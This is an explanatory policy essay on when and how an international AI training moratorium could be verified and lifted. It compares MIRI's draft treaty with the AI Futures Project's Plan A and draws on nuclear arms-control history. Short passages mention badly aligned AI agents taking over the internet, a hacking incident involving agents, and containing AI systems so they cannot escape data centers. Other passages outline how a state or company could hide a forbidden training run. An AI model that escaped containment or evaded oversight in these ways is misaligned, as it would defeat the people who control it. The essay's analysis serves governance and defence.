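# Verification and enforcement readiness as a condition for ending an AI training moratorium

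## What a training moratorium stops and what lifting it involves

An AI training moratorium is an agreed stop to AI training runs above a stated size, called the cap, for as long as the agreement specifies. Its supporters fear that developers will soon build systems that people cannot control, and they want time to solve that problem first. A moratorium stops developers from making bigger models but need not affect the AI that people already use. Lifting the moratorium, or resumption, means allowing frontier training (the training of the most capable models of the day) again under a higher cap.

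Governments that agreed to a training moratorium would have to decide when to end it. They could wait until researchers know how to make powerful AI safe. They could also require that the next limit be enforceable, and keep the moratorium until chip tracking, data-center monitoring, inspections and enforcement would catch and stop a violation in time. No moratorium is in force as of December 2026, so its rules exist only in proposals and any calculations about it are illustrative.

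### Training, inference and the size of a run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusting every parameter to reduce the error. Pre-training does this on a vast body of text and other data. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, for instance to make the model follow instructions or work through problems step by step. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters fixed, as chips do when they compute a chatbot's answer.

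A ban on large training runs therefore leaves all existing models in use, so it helps only if they are safe enough to keep using. This is one reason why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, want to halt large training runs early. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, which takes more invasive measures.

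Training and inference both consist of arithmetic, usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, which is written as a power of ten because it is so large. For example, 10^24 is a million billion billion. Computing power can be measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is any quantity of AI chips with the same computing power as one Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centers that does about 10^15 FLOP per second at peak. A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100-equivalents.

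Chips rarely run at their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. If a training run gets 40% of peak, each H100 does 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, and sixteen do 6.4×10^15. Those sixteen would need 10^22 ÷ (6.4×10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days, to reach 10^22 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take the same chips about five years.

Scher and colleagues get shorter times for sixteen H100s, 7.3 days and 2 years. They assume 50% use and training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Together these assumptions shorten the times by a factor of 2.5. Neither calculation is wrong, but a date estimated from a chip count is uncertain by about that much.

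The same division, again at 40% use, gives the times for larger clusters:

| H100-equivalents | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Frontier training takes so much computation that it has needed thousands of chips for months. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. One H100 at 40% use would need about 800 years for a run of that size, and 5,000 of them would need two months. The chips have to exchange results throughout the run, so it is much simpler to put them close together on fast links, with the power supply and cooling this involves, than to scatter them. Scher and colleagues base their case for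 verification on the facts that AI chips are expensive and specialized and that frontier work takes thousands of them.

That dependence on scale is weakening, though. By one estimate, the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about two years 10^24 FLOP would be enough to reach a capability that takes 10^25 now.

The bottom row of the table is the troubling one for a halt. Monitors might have good reason to believe that, to take an illustrative number, 100,000 H100-equivalents exist, but be unable to place them at any declared site, meaning a data center or chip cluster that its state has reported. If someone had networked those chips, they could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in a working day and one of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

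### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty in November 2025, with fifteen articles and commentary, and it is a convenient reference model. The treaty is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would lead to human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last decades.

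Under the draft, the rules for a training run depend on its size. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. From 10^22 to 10^24, the developer must report the run beforehand, give supervised access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Such a run may use only techniques on an approved list. Training above 10^24 is illegal. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to post-training and to any further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and the weights of many are free to download. No treaty could take those models back, but the 10^23 limit could stop people from modifying them through large-scale training.

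The ban would cover training runs well below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose such a low threshold because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms keep increasing what developers can achieve with a given amount of computing. They present their numbers as guesses that need further study. They acknowledge that the ban would sacrifice benefits from AI, end the American lead, create a risk that inspections leak secrets, open some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A government that does not share their view of the danger would find these drawbacks hard to accept.

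Outsiders cannot see how many FLOP a training run uses, so the draft ties its rules to chips. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. It must also submit a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of their chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Chips in different places count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, which makes it harder to pass off one large cluster as many small ones. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect few private owners. The threshold also fits the limits on training, since sixteen unregistered chips can reach 10^22 FLOP in weeks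 but need years to reach 10^24.

Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and each state would have to restrict research that makes training much cheaper or verification harder. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the arrangement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers, check how owners use their chips and propose threshold changes, which either country could veto.

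### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Monitoring is collecting information about chips and their use, such as registers, camera footage, power readings, and records of what a chip has computed. Verification is using that information and inspections to judge whether a party is following the rules. Enforcement is what other parties do to stop or punish a violation once they have found it.

Suppose a state has declared that a data center does only inference, but the center's power readings look more like training. Taking the readings is monitoring, for which researchers have so far built mostly prototype tools. Verification is deciding whether the readings come from a secret training run, an unusual but lawful workload or a faulty meter, and it can fail even when the data are perfect. If verification finds a secret run, the run will continue until somebody enforces the moratorium.

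Under the MIRI draft, a state has five days to respond to an inquiry. If the Executive Council then confirms a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against the facility. Five days is far too long for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, which a violator with 100,000 chips could finish the same day. It may be tolerable for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take 29 days on the same chips. The council's consensus rule is also a problem when the suspect is the United States or China, its only two members, because on a plain reading the suspect would have to vote for a finding against itself. The draft partly addresses this by having both countries maintain their own verification through their intelligence services, and by letting parties act on credible evidence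 that someone is trying to build superintelligence.

Readiness to end a halt means that verification and enforcement together meet a standard the parties have agreed on. Good monitoring alone is not enough, and neither is a system that detects every violation but only a week after the training run has finished.

### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in AI alignment research (making AI systems do what people intend). The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. A lasting rise in the cap therefore needs the consent of both the United States and China. The technical body may also allow activities it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, to exceed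 10^24 FLOP under oversight. Training above the cap could thus resume case by case, long before any announcement that the moratorium was ending.

A halt could also end without agreement. A party may withdraw on twelve months' notice, during which the others may try to ensure that it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and racing to build superintelligence.

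Raising the cap makes the monitors' job harder. Under a ban at 10^24 FLOP, any run of 10^25 FLOP is a violation, and evidence of large-scale training at an ordinary data center is enough to raise the alarm. If the parties then raise the cap to 10^26, large-scale training becomes lawful at many sites, and monitors have to tell a permitted run from the first part of a forbidden one. They would already face some of this difficulty during MIRI's halt, when most chips would still run inference and some would do approved training. But a higher cap leaves them less margin for error while also permitting more capable models.

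### Where things stand in December 2026

No government has agreed to halt AI training, and no existing international body could verify a halt. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

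The request became more urgent within weeks. Over the weekend of September 12, leaders of several AI companies called for slower frontier development. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) attributes the timing to AI's growing role in building its successors while safety measures kept failing. Leicht argues that companies would first have to agree on what "paced" development means and then on how to check compliance, and that the government would have to back them. President Donald Trump had indicated that he was not interested. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call as "fearmongering". Singer attributes this reaction partly to Beijing's suspicion that Washington wants to contain China's economy, and thinks it may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He also calls the science of verification "nascent",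 which is as much an obstacle as the politics.

Later that month Trump received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. Both governments said on September 26 that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of*, 2026). By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even a well-run channel would do little for verification, because it would carry only what a government chooses to report.

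Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no limit on training. Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders reached an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data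 centers abroad.

On December 6 Amodei said he opposes a pause by the American industry alone but would back a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). He called the chances of China joining "very low" and added, "but we should try" (AsiaOne 2026, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*).

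## Whether verification should come before the halt, during it, or before it ends

Amodei would support a freeze only if other countries can verify it, but that condition doesn't settle when verification must start. Governments could build the checks first and stop training only once the checks work. They could also stop first, roughly as MIRI proposes, and rely on existing tools while they build better ones. The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, would skip the early halt and let training continue under a verified limit that rises over time. The order matters because verification takes time to build, and models keep improving while developers keep training them.

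### Verifying before anyone stops

Amodei already held this position in June 2026, when he told Good Morning America that all relevant AI players, "including geopolitical adversaries", would have to agree to a pause and that it would have to be verifiable. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Anthropic Calls for Pause of Global AI Development*, Anthropic had just published a report saying it wanted the world to have the option of a pause but warning that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would race ahead.

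Even on these terms he is a reluctant supporter. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He still thinks a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). But he considers it more realistic that democracies will constrain China with security and export measures, and that China will slow down by itself because AI threatens the Communist Party. That slowdown would not require agreed inspections.

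The reason for insisting on verification is the worry that the United States could slow down without being able to make sure that China did the same, and would therefore have to keep racing. Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, describe this worry in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* but, as the title suggests, do not accept it. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American government that halted with no way to check on China would risk its lead by relying on China's word.

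Waiting for verification before halting could take too long, however. Amodei wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, if agents became more capable and stayed as badly aligned as those in a recent hacking incident. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology for monitoring data centers would take one to two years to get ready. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the danger could arrive before the monitoring is ready. The monitoring estimate also leaves out the time governments need to negotiate.

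Amodei's own first step would be quicker. He wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, as some banks do with resident supervisors, and Anthropic has begun to do this. Evaluators could see a forbidden training run only in companies and states that let them in, and China has little reason to admit them while the same plan asks Washington to deny it chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the September essay also called for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad.

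### Plan A: training under a verified ceiling

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

In the story, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The governments also trace the existing chips, 98.5% of which could be found by the story's estimate, and move them to licensed data centers where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI about as good as the best human experts. They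 keep these AI systems in data centers that the systems cannot escape, and use them to work on alignment.

Plan A therefore includes a halt, but it starts after years of verification and at a much higher level than MIRI's. The pause may continue indefinitely if nobody solves alignment, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with project leader Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

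Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote parts of Plan A, gives several reasons for not stopping at once. The biggest is that the deal could collapse before anyone had made use of it. A covert project using the few chips that the monitors missed might also reach dangerous AI after a decade or more. And chips and algorithms keep improving, so eventually someone could train a dangerous model on a university lab's hardware, and then no agreement could be verified. All three are reasons to finish within a decade or two, but they weigh less against a halt of two or three years.

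The ceiling is also harder to monitor than a limit on FLOP, because monitors have to know or predict what a model can do as well as how much computing went into it. Plan A partly deals with this by requiring companies to publish what happens in their frontier training data centers, including model designs and training methods. It would also let each side destroy the other's new data centers if the deal collapsed.

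The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks that even then there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He has also changed his mind about the order, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since much Chinese progress builds on American progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes the same view. This would start a slowdown without international verification, because Washington can inspect American companies under American law.

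Under Plan A, training continues before the monitoring equipment works, and until it does, nobody can check whether training stays under the ceiling. People who want to halt first are mostly worried about this period.

### The case for halting first

MIRI's proposal comes closest to this sequence, although it is not a pure case. Scher and colleagues would build up to the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Once the ban is in force, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips while engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices inside them. The argument for this order, with verification as a condition for resumption, has five premises:

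1. If frontier training continues, developers may build a model that does irreversible harm before anyone can verify a cap.
2. Monitors can check a halt well enough with the tools they have when it starts.
3. During the halt, governments can build the better tools that a higher cap requires.
4. The halt will hold until those tools are ready.
5. If governments raised the cap without those tools, a violator could pass off a forbidden run as a lawful one.

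If all of these are true, governments should halt now, build verification, and resume only when it works.

Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous it is to continue training. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and Amodei worries about the next year. Someone who shares neither view will see no reason to hurry and will prefer to set up verification first. But even if no disaster follows from waiting, governments may have to control inference as well as training, and they will have more chips to find.

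Building the tools during a halt looks affordable. According to 80,000 Hours, the first hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, and the equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. Access to the chips is harder to get. A company that cannot use its cluster for frontier training until verification works has a good reason to let engineers in, but a government that is behind and wants its rival to stay halted has a reason to stall. A rule of "no resumption until verification works" would let such a government block resumption without admitting it. The parties could limit this by agreeing in advance on which tests the system must pass and what each of them must provide for the tests.

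### Why a halt is easier to check than a cap

The main objection to halting first is that monitors who cannot police a cap cannot police a halt either, because they would have the same meters, inspectors and incomplete chip registers.

The reply is that inspectors would have an easier question to answer during a halt. If the halt bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, a declared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents would pass the limit in seven hours by training one model on the whole cluster. An inspector who finds it still training that model after a day has found a violation and does not need to know anything else about the run.

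Suppose that governments raise the cap to 10^26 FLOP. The same cluster could then lawfully train a model for 29 days. A forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 290 days and would look like a lawful one for the first 29, so the inspector has to count the FLOP. The developer could stop at 9×10^25 FLOP, move the partly trained model to another site and continue there under a new name, so the inspector also needs to know where each model came from. Raising the cap before monitors can do both would therefore be risky.

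The reply is weaker when inference continues on the same chips, as it would under MIRI's draft. Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents serving customers. If it secretly diverts a tenth of them to training, it can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month while the rest keep serving customers as declared. Some training also resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it to favor the successful ones, which means that much of the computing consists of running the model.

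Plan A has the same difficulty. It would keep the data centers that serve customers private, but somebody would still have to show that nobody is training models in them. Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop kits that would restrict existing chips to inference. If such kits worked, they would help a halt at least as much as a cap.

A stricter halt would be easier to verify, but governments would have to give up more ordinary AI use. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They rejected this option because it would also take away the AI that people already use.

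For hidden sites, a lower limit makes verification harder. At the speeds assumed here, about 80 H100-equivalents can complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a year, while a run of 10^26 takes about 8,000. To catch every violation of the halt, monitors would have to find much smaller clusters than they would under the higher cap. They may not need to catch every violation, since dozens of existing models already took more than 10^24 FLOP to train. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, after five years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve as much as a run of about 2.4×10^26 does now.

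MIRI would slow this by restricting research on algorithms, but verifying such a restriction has little to do with chips. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. That may be workable, but a few researchers with a good idea are much harder to spot than a data center. Still, a halt is easier to check than a cap at large declared sites, where most of the chips are. This is a good reason to start a halt before monitors can police a higher cap, as long as they can already inspect those sites.

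### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

Governments have tried halting nuclear tests before verification was in place. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva to work out how to police a test ban. They recommended some 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten on ships, with inspections of suspicious events. President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year once treaty talks began on October 31, and Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped too.

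The pause rested on parallel announcements rather than a treaty, and nobody built the stations. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first, and the pause went on. It allowed laboratories to keep designing weapons, and Los Alamos carried out a few dozen experiments with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT, mainly to check that warheads would not go off by accident. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and had tested three more by the following spring.

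Meanwhile the talks on verification went badly. Data from American underground tests in October 1958 showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. The United States responded with a serious program of detection research, Project Vela, so the pause led to better science but not to an agreement on access. In 1960 Moscow offered three inspections a year on its territory, while Washington wanted about twenty.

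The Soviet Union ended the pause openly, announcing on August 30, 1961, that it would resume testing and doing so on September 1. Over the next two months it set off more than fifty devices, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September. The Soviet series must have taken months to prepare, and in March 1962 President John F. Kennedy said the experience had taught Americans "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

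The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958–1961 offers evidence both for and against halting before verification is in place. Three rival governments kept their promise without inspections for almost three years, and no evidence has emerged that any of them secretly carried out a full-scale test in that time. But the halt did not lead to the verification system that was supposed to follow it. Better seismometers would not have prevented the moratorium from ending, because the Soviet Union resumed testing openly. The Americans lacked warning of the Soviet preparations and a plan for responding to them.

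An AI halt without verification would probably do worse than an unverified halt to nuclear testing. Other countries could detect a nuclear test in the atmosphere from thousands of miles away, whereas a training run gives off heat and uses electricity much like any other work in a data center. A sudden exit might also have worse consequences. Kokotajlo points out that computing power would keep growing during a slowdown, so if the deal failed, developers might race with ten or even a hundred times as much as before. A halt may not last, since agreements vary widely in how long they hold. According to Astral Codex Ten, the START treaties on nuclear arsenals survived for decades and the nuclear deal with Iran for barely two years. Monitoring that takes one or two years to build could be ready before even a short-lived deal ended, but only if work starts at once.

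### When MIRI would lift the restrictions

Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting restrictions, and leave the details open to debate. Alignment research should be a strong field with a years-long record of solving problems. Experts should agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work. There should be strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous AI, and a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. Leaders might also want progress on unemployment, concentration of power or the risk of war. Scher and colleagues write that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short.

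These conditions are mainly about making AI safe, and only the monitored project involves verification. That focus is reasonable, since even excellent monitoring would not make it safe to train a model that nobody can control. But the record of alignment successes would be hard to interpret. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in more advanced systems, and during a halt researchers would have only today's models and smaller ones to work on. Amodei is more hopeful. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but that current models can teach researchers a great deal.

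Supporters of Plan A complain that MIRI has no exit plan. They say banning so much AI research would slow work on alignment, and the halt might collapse before anyone had solved it. They would rather train the most capable systems that people can still control and use them for safety research. MIRI's defenders answer that the treaty's governing body can change the rules once developers present credible safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough. The body could also grant extra computing power to safety researchers who showed they needed it. MIRI's defenders think writing a more specific plan now would mean pretending to know things that people will understand better later. Plan A's supporters reply that once this body starts approving larger training runs, the world is more or less following Plan A.

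They have a point, and it narrows the dispute. Both sides expect monitored training to resume eventually. They disagree about how capable AI should be when the long pause begins, and about whether more capable AI would help with alignment or bring disaster closer. A co-author of Plan A wrote in the discussion of the plan that "Plan S", an alternative with a much longer delay, might even be better.

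Governments can already decide which violations they need to catch, how quickly and how reliably, and they can test monitors against staged violations while the halt is in force. MIRI's conditions call for a monitored project but don't specify how good the monitoring would have to be. MIRI's defenders are right that nobody can say today what would prove a superintelligence safe, but that doesn't justify leaving the standard for verification undefined.

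## What counts as good enough verification

According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, no treaty is "100% verifiable". Governments that want to end a moratorium therefore have to decide which violations they can tolerate missing. A promise to catch secret training runs is weak unless it specifies what size of run monitors would catch, how soon after it starts, and with what probability. Because a system could catch every violator by accusing everyone, governments also need to set a limit on false alarms.

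George Perkovich and James Acton, who had studied how states might abolish nuclear weapons, wrote in a Carnegie Endowment (2010) publication that even with perfect verification, governments would have to deter and defeat any state that chose to cheat. They agreed with another expert, Patricia Lewis, that verification has historically worked much better than enforcement. A standard that covered only detection would therefore leave out the weaker part.

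### Adequate or effective

During arms talks with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, the US government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. Officials in the Reagan administration thought this too lax, because they believed that the Soviet Union broke treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that tolerating this was politically damaging. They asked for "effective verification", which also covered smaller violations that might need a political response. *The Verification Issue*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation, went further and argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, as with the SS-25 missile. But the Congressional Research Service found that the two standards looked much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate.

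Paul Nitze, Reagan's former negotiator on medium-range missiles, gave the best-known version of the test in December 1987. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed a treaty banning those missiles, and Nitze said America needed to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". He admitted that the Soviets might still hide a missile. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right in America. He argued hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviets could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the Americans noticing.

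Nitze's critics soon had an intelligence estimate they could cite. Moscow declared about 650 SS-20 missiles and the CIA estimated about 700, but the Defense Intelligence Agency believed there were 1,000 to 1,200, according to press clippings in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). If the DIA was right, hundreds of missiles were missing from the Soviet count. Under Nitze's test that was no reason to reject the treaty, and the Senate approved it.

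Nitze's argument is less reassuring about unaccounted-for chips. A missile that nobody can test becomes unreliable, but 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents could train a model without leaving the building. They would need electricity, cooling and engineers, which an intelligence agency might notice, but nothing as conspicuous as a test flight. The violation would also not have to stay secret for long. Allan Krass, who wrote about the politics of verification, pointed out that a state trying to gain a military edge by cheating must keep its violation secret until it uses the new capability. For hidden missiles that could mean years, but a violator with those chips needs 29 days of secrecy to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, after which it could copy and move the model.

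### The IAEA's numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civilian nuclear material to detect any attempt to turn it into weapons. Unlike Nitze, it works with published figures. Its unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". This is a cautious definition, and it allows for material lost in manufacturing. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, and sets a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a sudden diversion:

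| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in pure unirradiated compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

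The IAEA bases its manufacturing times on the pessimistic assumption that the state already has the facilities it needs, has rehearsed with dummy parts and has assembled the rest of the bomb. On that assumption, a state with plutonium metal could have the plutonium parts ready well within the one-month goal.

The IAEA used two detection probabilities for its accounting checks, 90% where it wanted a high chance of noticing a diversion and 20% where a low chance was enough. It usually kept the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, to limit how many discrepancies inspectors had to investigate. The agency's 2022 glossary still lists the quantities and manufacturing times, but the corresponding chapter no longer lists the fixed detection goals or the two probabilities. The agency now sets performance targets for each state, such as the required chance of detecting the diversion of one significant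 quantity within a given period.

Most of this carries over to AI, with the significant run replacing the significant quantity and completion time replacing the time to make bomb parts. The pessimistic assumption also makes sense, since a violator could lawfully write its code and prepare its data before the first forbidden FLOP. The IAEA distinguishes a sudden diversion from a slow one, in which a state removes a little material at a time. A company with a million H100-equivalents could secretly complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in one month by diverting a tenth of them, or in nine and a half months by diverting 1%. The slower diversion would leave a much smaller discrepancy each day, so monitors would need a method for each case.

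### Three inspections or seven

Published numbers do not prevent political disputes about them, as the United States and the Soviet Union found when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew its offer of three inspections a year, saying that the West only wanted to send in spies, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. A year later, after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, again offered two or three because he thought an American negotiator had said that two to four would be enough. Kennedy's (1963) *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* replied that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten, down from the 12 to 20 Washington had wanted earlier. Khrushchev answered that he still thought inspection unnecessary and had offered it only for the sake of an agreement.

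The Americans had some technical reasons for their numbers. William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought intelligence could explain perhaps half of them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Official policy was still to ask for ten inspections, but Foster thought six would be acceptable. Twelve days later, at a meeting with Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara estimated that there were about 60 suspicious events a year and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test. The United States then lowered its request to seven.

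None of these quotas gave a high chance of catching a particular test. If 25 tremors remained unexplained and inspectors chose among them at random, seven visits would cover 28% of them and three visits 12%. The American case depended on the belief that a single secret test would have little value. Foster's staff thought that the Soviets might get away with one or a few small tests, but not with a meaningful series. In a rebuttal attached to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963), the CIA director, John McCone, argued that the Soviets could escape detection by spreading tests over several places and still learn something useful about weapons. Better seismometers could have helped settle the disagreement about detection, but not the one about how much a few hidden tests would matter.

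Several officials looked for a way around the deadlock. Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, noted in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, far from most military secrets. He argued that three inspections anywhere in the country plus two reserved for the Kurils would deter cheating about as well as five anywhere. In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suggested a quota spread over several years. According to their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections before the procedures, while the West thought the number depended on the procedures. In August the three governments signed a treaty that avoided the need for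 inspections by leaving underground tests legal.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a lesson for AI from this. It argues that each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that no seismologist had produced it. That is largely right, although better seismology did help bring the American number down. An earlier American background paper in the ICAAD archive had rejected any quota based on "a purely political decision", yet by 1963 Washington was asking for seven inspections and privately considering five or six. AI negotiators would do better to agree first on what a violator could gain from a training run of a given size. Otherwise they will argue about inspections when they actually disagree about the danger.

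### What makes a run significant

Not every illegal run is an emergency, since dozens of existing models were trained with more than MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. A significant run is the smallest illegal run harmful enough that someone must stop it before it finishes. It may be many times larger than the limit.

FLOP are a natural unit for verification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that inspectors can detect and count computing power, most of which is held by a few companies, while even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models. But a FLOP count is only a proxy for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that proving a developer stayed under a FLOP limit doesn't show that the limit achieves its purpose, which takes a separate analysis.

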